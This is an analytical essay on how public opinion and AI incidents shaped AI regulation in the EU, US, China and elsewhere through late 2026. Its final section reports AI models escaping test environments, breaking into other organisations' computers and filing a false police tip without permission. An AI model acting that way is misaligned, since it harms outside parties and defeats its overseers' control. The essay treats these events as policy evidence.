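Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other events at the time. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, recruited 491 people in December 2025, most of them through a Chinese research platform, and asked them to consider using AI for health advice. Each person read a short text that emphasised either convenience or the danger of wrong answers and missed warning signs, described the system as either a specialist medical model or a general chatbot, and reported that earlier users had found it either better or worse than expected.

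The emphasis on danger clearly raised perceived risk, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings that the other factors did not explain. But on average it did not change their attitude to using the system or their intention to use it. The specialist label and the good report from earlier users improved all three. The most favourable average attitude, 5.36 out of 7, came from people who had read about the dangers, a specialist model and a good report. The warning apparently gave people more reason to value evidence of competence.

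This differs from Frewer's results on GM food, where bad publicity did more than raise perceived risk. Experience may explain the difference, because 455 of the 491 participants had already used AI for health information. If so, alarming coverage of AI may lead people to call for testing and certification more readily than to refuse to use the product. The evidence is thin, because participants read one text and answered straight away, whereas the British newspaper campaign lasted weeks. The texts also covered either benefits or dangers, with no neutral version, so the study can't show which of the two moved the ratings.

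Laws need some political pressure, but worried people do not always act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper argues that campaigns about everyday concerns could make AI matter more to voters and so create demand for structural rules.

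Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, planned similar experiments in Britain and the United States, with eight conditions in each. Its British trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. It indexed the results so that the most mobilising harm scored 100.

| Harm that people read about | Score |
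|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Damage to human relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harm that was happening now and that affected others they felt responsible for. The two studies had similar results on extinction but not on jobs, which ranked near the top in one and well below the environment in the other. Different samples and lists of harms could explain the difference. Timing may matter too, as the researchers noticed more anger about child safety in the weeks when a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok was in the news.

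These results fit the prediction about vivid harms better than the one about signal value. An AI system that escaped its test would be a strong sign of future danger, but if that danger is extinction, the escape may move fewer people to act than a polluting data centre would. The framework's creators could reply that signal value belongs to events that have happened, while extinction messages describe a possibility. Nobody in the British trial read about such an event, so the trial can't settle the question.

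In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Campaigners can also reach lawmakers without mass pressure. The largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. ControlAI, another campaign group, used the same risk and a team of three to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures.

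## AI rules by region, as they stood in July 2026

By 30 July 2026 the European Union, China and South Korea had binding rules on AI for their whole markets. Japan had an AI law without penalties, and Britain relied on its existing regulators. The United States had no general federal law, but California and New York had passed laws on the most powerful models. The strictness of these rules is hard to judge from a list of laws, because large fines may not apply yet, and a law may keep a product off the market without setting any fine of its own.

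### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) describes the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as scraping photographs of faces to build a recognition database. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications or helps doctors make a diagnosis, must meet strict requirements. At the third level, companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. At the lowest, which includes spam filters and video games, makers have no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Developers must document these models, and must also test the most powerful ones for serious risks and report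 serious incidents involving them.

Unlike GM crops in Europe, most AI products do not need government approval in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. It may do this itself for most stand-alone systems. General-purpose models do not need this assessment before release.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's AI Office received its full enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, so on 30 July the Commission still could not fine a developer for breaking rules that had applied for almost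 a year.

The duties for high-risk systems have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it will also ban "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI law, and in 2025 it twice declined to override state AI laws. That summer the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have done so from the budget bill, and in December Republican leaders left a similar one out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

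Days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the task force began work in January 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Under the order, states with AI laws could also lose broadband money (Fortune, 2026). An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws, so those laws stayed in place.

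In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft Great American AI Act, the latest attempt to override state AI rules (discussed in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate models already in use, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Congress had not passed it by the end of July.

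The White House has also moved towards checks before release, but only voluntary ones. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for the government to review advanced models before companies release them, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI* (2026). The Daily Signal reported that the order asks companies to allow 30 days for this review.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of any frontier model must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, the governor asked for expert advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and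 colleagues (2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, all of which the law includes.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covers much the same companies and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### China, South Korea, Japan and Britain

China comes closest to requiring approval before use. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also require content to reflect "core socialist values". They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a firm may build and test a model privately without following them. Since September 2025, separate measures have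 required companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a notice that people can see or hear, and to put a hidden mark in the file. Europe's comparable duty to mark AI-generated content started eleven months later.

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label the output of generative AI, manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as hiring and health care, and take safety measures for very large models. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

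Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 mostly directs the government to support AI research and use. Officials may investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the act contains no penalties. The British government has asked existing regulators to apply broad principles such as safety and fairness within their own fields, according to Currie and colleagues. A private member's bill in the House of Lords proposed a central AI authority, but the government does not have to support such bills.

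| Place and rule | Status on 30 July 2026 | Scope | Approval before use | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act (2024) | In force in part; high-risk duties postponed | Most AI, by use, and general-purpose models | No official approval in most cases; high-risk systems will need a conformity assessment | €35 million or 7% of turnover, for banned practices |
| EU: Digital Omnibus (2026) | In force; nudification ban due 2 December 2026 | Amends the AI Act | None added | Same as for other banned practices |
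| US: federal government | No general law; executive orders in effect | Federal agencies, and developers who volunteer | Voluntary review | None for developers |
| California: frontier act (2025) | In force | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (2025) | Signed, due 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
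| China: generative AI measures (2023) | In force | Generative AI services for the public | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway opinion | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| China: labelling measures (2025) | In force | AI-generated content | None | Penalties under other laws |
| South Korea: framework act (2024) | In force, fines deferred | High-impact uses, generative AI and very large models | None | 30 million won |
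| Japan: promotion act (2025) | In force | AI research and use in general | None | None |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Existing regulators, by field | None for AI as such | Penalties under existing laws |

The maximum fines differ widely. The Commission could fine a hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, while California could seek up to $1 million for each violation and South Korea up to about $20,000.

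### A law proposed before most people had used a chatbot

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. Few Europeans then had opinions about AI that could have influenced their governments, which is a problem for the Order account.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) traces the proposed AI Act to a series of official commitments. In 2017 the heads of government asked for urgent attention to AI. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation in 2019, as she prepared to lead the Commission. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020, and the European Parliament called for a law that October. Commission slides present the act as "classic" internal market rules, in line with existing product safety law. This fits the Institution account well, because officials treated AI as they already treated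 toys and medical devices.

The EU's 1990 directive on GM organisms was also a market law passed before any public alarm. Two cases aren't many, but they make the directive look less like an accident.

The AI Act was proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Currie and colleagues write that the release of generative AI models "spurred" the Act, but it could not have prompted the proposal. ChatGPT did give negotiators a reason to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal did not contain. In 2023 Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Public attention therefore affected what the law covered and how quickly lawmakers finished it.

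Specialists had noticed AI's harms by 2021, even if the public had not, but this is weak support for the Order account because they had noticed the benefits too. A brief that Stanford HAI published in June 2021 described excitement about scientific discoveries alongside growing research on risks, and the Commission's memorandum opens with what AI could do for medicine, farming and the environment. Congress passed nothing, although specialists in the United States had read the same research.

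The other regions are harder to explain with the Order account. People in Europe, the United States, South Korea and Japan could all try ChatGPT within the same few weeks, and they heard about its mistakes and misuse at about the same time. If the order of events was nearly the same in all four places, it cannot explain why South Korea wrote fines into its law and Japan did not. Only China differs much, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. Chinese officials published draft rules in April 2023, when few people in the country had used a Chinese chatbot.

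The narrower version of the Order account, in which early restrictions last only if they keep people away from the benefits, fits Europe's AI rules better. The AI Act never kept Europeans from using chatbots, and they continued to use them while lawmakers argued. So Europe had none of the lock-in that kept GM food off its shelves, and lawmakers postponed the act's central duties before they took effect.

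### Fake sexual images and the postponed duties

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties and simplify other parts of the Act. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, lawmakers later added the ban on nudification apps because of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature on the social network X, and within days users were making sexualised pictures of real women and girls.

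Estimates of the number of sexual images differ. The non-profit AI Forensics estimated at least 6,700 on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web, while *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) gives about 6,700 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another non-profit, estimated three million in less than two weeks, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026). That is more than 8,900 an hour, much closer to the hourly figure.

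On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban AI nudity apps, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported. In March the Commission confirmed that the AI Act did not prohibit such systems. The governments and the Parliament put a ban in their negotiating positions that month and agreed on the text in May. The amendment came into force about seven months after Grok's new feature appeared, whereas the duties for high-risk systems will start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

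This sequence supports the prediction that vivid harms with someone to blame are regulated before diffuse ones. Heinz and Batista Cabanas mention earlier apps such as DeepNude and cite a UNICEF study that found at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025. That harm was already very large when the Commission drafted its proposal. The Grok case added a famous owner, a large company and a story that newspapers could follow from day to day.

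The EU also weakened a duty to train staff. The AI Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Few, if any, of the Act's other rules come closer to addressing the slow problem of people relying on systems they do not understand. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies need only take measures to support their staff's knowledge and do not have to guarantee any particular level. The Commission expected its original version of this change to save businesses €222.75 million a year, just over half of the savings it predicted from the whole proposal (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

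Other governments also acted on sexual images while they hesitated over AI in general. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, one of the few AI-related laws Congress has passed, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In early 2026, a new offence of creating such images came into force in Britain, which has no general AI law. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Even Trump's December order made an exception for child safety in its plan to override state laws, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

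But there are other explanations for the different speeds. A ban on a type of image needs no technical standards, whereas companies cannot easily show that a hiring system is accurate and fair until there are written standards for measuring this. The preamble to the amendment attributes the delay to missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which would have caused problems however vivid the harms were. Lawmakers may also move faster when extending a rule that nearly everyone accepts. Sexual abuse images were already illegal almost everywhere, and a Dutch court ordered Grok disabled in the Netherlands under existing law months before the European ban.

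Europe also adopted its rules on diffuse harms first. The high-risk rules, adopted in 2024, deal with discrimination and opaque decisions in hiring and other fields. Lawmakers added the ban on fake sexual images two years later. The prediction holds only if a harm "comes under a rule" when the rule starts to apply, which is when the rule becomes stringent in practice.

The ban does not stop companies from building models that can make such images. A provider breaks the rule if the system is meant to make them, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Users break it only if they set out to make the images. The ban does not cover cartoons, or pictures made with the person's consent.

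### Why opponents of the delay could win a ban

The Amplification account can explain why politicians wanted the ban, but not how they got it into a law about simplification. The old timetable helped them do that. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems would begin on 2 August 2026 unless a new law took effect first, so everyone who wanted a delay needed the Omnibus to pass quickly. This gave bargaining power to anyone who could hold it up.

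France and Spain had pressed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the law without it, according to The Next Web. They had enough votes to do so, since four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can stop a law and these four represent about 46%. The Greens, who called the Omnibus an attempt at deregulation, claim credit for the amendment that put the ban in the Parliament's version (Greens/EFA). Talks stalled in the spring over AI in products that other EU laws already cover, but the Omnibus took effect six days before the deadline.

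In the GM dispute, a blocking minority used the voting rules to stop approvals, and the delay kept the crops out. With the AI Act, delay would have let strict rules take effect, so governments threatened to block the vote in order to add another rule. The Institution account explains both outcomes by what would have happened without an agreement.

### Rules and enthusiasm

Social amplification research also predicts lighter rules where people see more benefit in AI. Based on the 2026 Ipsos survey, it would predict the lightest rules in China, much stricter ones in western Europe and the strictest in the United States.

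The actual order is the exact reverse when regions are ranked by approval before use. China requires a security assessment before many public launches, the EU will require companies to check high-risk systems, and the US government only invites developers to take part in a review. The EU ranks first by largest fine, but the United States is still last.

China could reasonably be left out when testing the prediction, because its assessments may not be a response to fear of AI. Currie and colleagues describe the Chinese approach as aligning AI with state ideology and putting control ahead of transparency, and officials can want to control political speech even if the public isn't anxious about AI. But leaving China out removes the country most enthusiastic about AI, and the two remaining places are only six points apart in the survey.

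South Korea is a better fit. Its people were the least worried in Pew's 2025 survey, and its government wrote a binding law with very small fines, then put off collecting them. Malaysia shows the limits of this reasoning, because its government blocked Grok over a particular harm even though most Malaysians think well of AI.

With so few cases, even a perfect match would prove little. If three places are ranked by strictness and by enthusiasm, the two rankings will agree perfectly by chance one time in six. With five places the chance falls to one in 120, but only if each government decided independently, and some did not. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and South Korea's "high-impact" category looks much like the EU's "high-risk" one.

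The fifty American states would make a better test because they share one federal constitution, legislators in most of them introduced AI bills in 2024, and pollsters have already measured opinion in each. A researcher could check whether states with more worried residents passed stricter laws. California alone doesn't settle the question, because worry led by only a modest margin there. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% as optimistic or excited.

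### What companies asked for and what they got

The Digital Omnibus is the best evidence for the Interest account. In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). The Polish government had already proposed something similar to the other member states, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. The Commission at first declined a general pause, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

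Trade groups may also have influenced the details. The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for those two dates to be fixed, and they are the dates in the law. The governments may have been willing to fix them anyway. Consumer and civil liberties groups opposed the delay but did not stop it.

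The companies got only part of what they wanted. The EU delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI built into regulated products (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Telecoms companies had wanted the duties to wait until a year after the standards were ready. The EU did not pause the rules for general-purpose models, though Mistral, which makes such models, had signed the letter. Companies that use AI in their own products and services had the most success, and Europe has many more of them than developers of large models.

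Much of the argument in both Europe and the United States concerned foreign competitors. The 46 executives warned that the rules put Europe's AI ambitions at risk, and Trump argued that separate state rules were too dangerous in a race with China. The technology industry praised the White House's March 2026 plan to override state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Competition with China does not explain China's own rules, although officials there softened them. The April 2023 draft covered both the development and use of generative AI products, but the final version left out work that companies do not offer to the public.

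The location of AI developers predicts US federal policy better than public opinion does. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, yet of the governments in the table, only Japan's and Britain's have lighter rules. The developers' location also helps explain what the state laws leave out. California's act requires no approval and caps each penalty at $1 million. New York's legislature first passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million.

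But interests did not decide everything. California passed a frontier law even though so many of the leading developers are there, and the Senate voted 99–1 against something the industry wanted. According to The Next Web, White House officials opposed a Republican state legislator's bill that covered only the largest developers and capped penalties at $1 million. They also put pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Their effort to stop such modest bills suggests that the industry's supporters could not count on winning in the states.

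To stop state laws from taking effect, the American industry needed Congress to pass a law, and Congress finds it much easier to do nothing. Federal rules largely kept the states out of regulating GM crops, but no federal law does this for AI, and a developer that sells nationwide will find it hard to ignore the rules of its home state. European companies, by contrast, faced a strict law that had already passed and had a set date for taking effect. They got a delay because enough governments and members of the European Parliament wanted one before that date arrived.

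## Whether AI incidents lead to stricter rules

Governments had settled all of these rules by the end of July 2026, just as AI companies began to disclose that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' computers. Alarm grew over the following weeks. Since the rules in place when the disclosures began are on record, the rest of 2026 is a before-and-after test of whether such events make regulation stricter.

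On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts demanded a strong response. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported the same day that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought a broad AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections and probably also in the short session after them.

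### What a shock can do to a law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change policy. He used "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that harms an identifiable place or group, or shows that it could suffer greater harm. Officials and the public learn about it at almost the same time. Such an event gives people who already wanted a change an example that everyone recognises, and makes it harder for their opponents to keep the subject off the agenda. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months later.

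The AI disclosures only partly fit this definition. They were sudden and pointed to greater harm. But unlike an oil company whose tanker has run aground, the AI companies learned of the incidents before the public did and could announce them together with their own account of the cause and the remedy.

The economist Anthony Downs, however, argued in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* that public alarm tends to fade. In his "issue-attention cycle", only specialists care about a problem until a dramatic event alarms the public, which at first believes in a quick solution. People gradually learn what the solution would cost and who would have to give something up, become discouraged or bored, and turn to something else. Downs added that the agencies and programmes governments create during the excited period usually survive it.

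Birkland and Downs therefore disagree less than it seems. If lawmakers finish a rule while people are still alarmed, the rule can outlast the alarm, as Europe's rules on GM crops did. If the public loses interest before then, lawmakers may produce little except statements. Much depends on whether a bill is ready and how fast a legislature can pass it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that Congress tends to find votes from both parties after crises, and gives the 2022 gun safety law as an example. President Biden signed it a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Yet many earlier massacres had led to no comparable federal law, so the shock alone cannot explain why this one passed.

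Bommasani and colleagues argue that openings for new rules do not last and that early choices are hard to reverse. They cite the Morris worm of 1988, a program that Cornell student Robert Tappan Morris wrote to count the machines connected to the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had been writing about weak computer security since at least 1976, and the press covered the worm heavily. But the authorities prosecuted Morris under an existing law, a court gave him probation, a fine and community service, and the security weaknesses remained.

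This is a good example of a legal system responding to an incident without addressing its cause. It is a weaker guide to what voters will demand over AI, because few voters used the internet in 1988.

### When everyone knows who is responsible

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined whether AI incidents have more consequences when there is an obvious culprit. They used 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on the press, and compared all the incidents with the 48 for which the database's editors had recorded a response.

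| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation built and ran the system | About 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knew who built it or who ran it | 9.4% | 29% |

Four in five of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude pictures of their female classmates. Parents organised, the police investigated, the local council spoke out, and people called for new laws, although nobody had recovered the pictures. By contrast, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, the company responded with a blog post.

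Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised over deepfakes partly because they had no other recourse. A person harmed by a known company can complain to it or sue it under existing law, but a person harmed by an anonymous user may need a new law. This complicates the idea that harms with someone to blame are regulated soonest. The Grok scandal, however, supports that idea, since a famous company supplied the tool and a European ban followed.

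However, the 29% amounts to only about 14 incidents, and most of the recorded "responses" were reactions from parents, campaigners or lawmakers, not statements from the companies. Fake nude pictures of schoolgirls would also cause outrage regardless of who made them. The researchers warn that the database reflects what English-language journalists find surprising and what a few editors have time to enter. At most, the study gives a reason to expect that incidents involving named companies will lead to investigations more easily than to new laws.

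### From the July disclosures to the September warnings

The sequence started the week before 30 July, when OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). That disclosure led OpenAI's rival Anthropic to check its own records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI, and then Anthropic on 30 July, disclose that models entered real outside systems during tests |
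| August to 9 September | Meta confirms a similar case, and Anthropic's count of cases rises to four |
| Second week of September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, says he has resigned from Anthropic; other current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI also voice fears |
| 14 September | AI-related shares fall worldwide after heads of large AI companies call for a slower pace |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports that one of its models had acted on real websites without permission, including a false tip to Philadelphia police in July |

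Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test records, found three incidents, told the organisations affected and suspended the tests that could reach the internet. The company found no evidence of lasting harm. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) covers the Meta case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026) report that the Philadelphia police marked Claude's false tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

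Part of this sequence occurred because one company's disclosure prompted another to search for incidents, and the search found some that had already happened. The number of known incidents rose quickly, but there was no proof that the models were becoming more dangerous week by week.

Coxon said he had left partly because developers themselves "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. Press accounts from Washington date the rush of activity in Congress to these warnings more than to the July disclosures. Solender counted several new efforts by members of both parties in the week after the staff spoke out. But Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited the incidents in a letter demanding a vote, writing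 that swarms of AI agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. It seems that the resignation put the issue in the news and the incidents served as evidence.

### Bills, subpoenas and declarations

Official responses after 30 July were proposed or binding rules, investigations under existing law, or declarations. The table also lists other causes, because an incident does not necessarily cause the responses that follow it.

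| Response | Type | Other causes, or steps already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in Congress, September onwards | Proposed rules | Several bills predate the incidents |
| Anthropic's own draft bill, published 16 October | Proposal from a company | The industry's long effort to replace state laws |
| US–China dialogue on AI, September | Agreement to talk | Rivalry between the two countries |
| Suits by eight state attorneys general, 14 October | Action under existing law | Harm to chatbot users; Florida sued in June |
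| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, confirmed mid-October | Investigation | Existing powers over consumer protection; the probe began in the summer |
| Chinese planning agency's promise, 3 November | Promise of rules | An AI law was on the government's legislative plan in 2023 |
| Local votes on data centres, 3 November | Mostly binding local limits | Electricity bills, water, air pollution |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Declaration | A series of AI summits since 2023 |
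| UN appeal, 23 November | Declaration | UN work on AI since before 2026 |

Congress had several bipartisan AI bills to consider. One, introduced in 2025 by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" in powerful models and new federal power to order shutdowns. A bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would make large developers publish safety plans and would override some state laws. Senate negotiators also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps against harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws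 (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

None of these bills had become law by early December. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill was close to having enough support. President Trump called the extinction fears a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could "self-police". The House was about to begin a six-week recess lasting until after the election. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a president's opposition matters even before a bill reaches his desk. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills still in committee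 while members planned for the Congress that convenes in January.

European governments could add their ban on nudification apps to a law that had a deadline, while American lawmakers had draft bills after the scandal but no must-pass law to add them to.

A federal law could leave AI less strictly regulated than if Congress did nothing. Several of the proposals would replace state laws, and the California and New York acts are the only binding American rules aimed specifically at the most powerful models. The bill that Anthropic had been circulating would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and the company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws (The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*,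 October 2026). Bommasani and colleagues describe a precedent in tobacco, where weaker federal regulation overrode states' attempts to act more forcefully. The campaigners who wrote to the Senate on 16 September feared the same outcome for AI and asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The subpoenas are the official response most directly connected to the incidents. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). As with the Morris worm, officials used an existing law, in this case one against unfair or deceptive business practices. The investigation could still matter a good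 deal, since Anthropic said it might have to change how it designs models as a result.

The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). These allegations do not depend on a model leaving its test environment.

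Other countries responded mostly with statements and promises. The United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards covering the whole life of a system (ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, November 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, then asked countries to develop a global framework for AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera's *UN chief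 calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The US-China reporting channel is the most concrete of these measures, but it places no obligations on developers.

Some binding rules took effect in these months, but largely for reasons other than the alarm. The European Commission gained its power to fine the developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, and the ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December, but lawmakers had adopted both before Anthropic's disclosure. In October China began requiring exporters to register certain AI technologies in advance, pending a final list of controls (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, October 2026). That rule is new, and the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, but it governs exports and stems mainly from China's rivalry with the United States.

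It is not even certain when the official interest began. In June 2026, *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) already described a "regulatory spring", after an Anthropic model proved able to find thousands of software weaknesses and Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. Governments' attitudes were therefore already changing when the July disclosures came.

### Did rules follow what the incidents seemed to reveal?

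If the prediction based on signal value is right, incidents that hurt nobody should still have changed the rules. The 1988 list of events by Kasperson and colleagues includes chemicals spreading beyond a waste site and officials resigning for reasons of conscience. AI models entering outside systems during tests closely resemble the first event, and Coxon's departure resembles the second, although he was a researcher, not a manager.

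By that standard, both events should have had large consequences, and politically they did. They caused almost no reported damage, yet senators cited them in demanding a vote and share prices fell around the world. No new safety rules followed within four months, so the prediction holds for what politicians discuss but has so far failed for the rules they enact.

Four months is too short for a fair test. The Oil Pollution Act took seventeen months, and about two and a half years passed between the arrival of GM soybeans in Europe and the ministers' declarations of June 1999. A fair test must also compare AI incidents with deadly but familiar accidents, as the prediction does. The closest examples in 2026 are the deaths in the attorneys general's complaints, and those also produced no new rules, only lawsuits.

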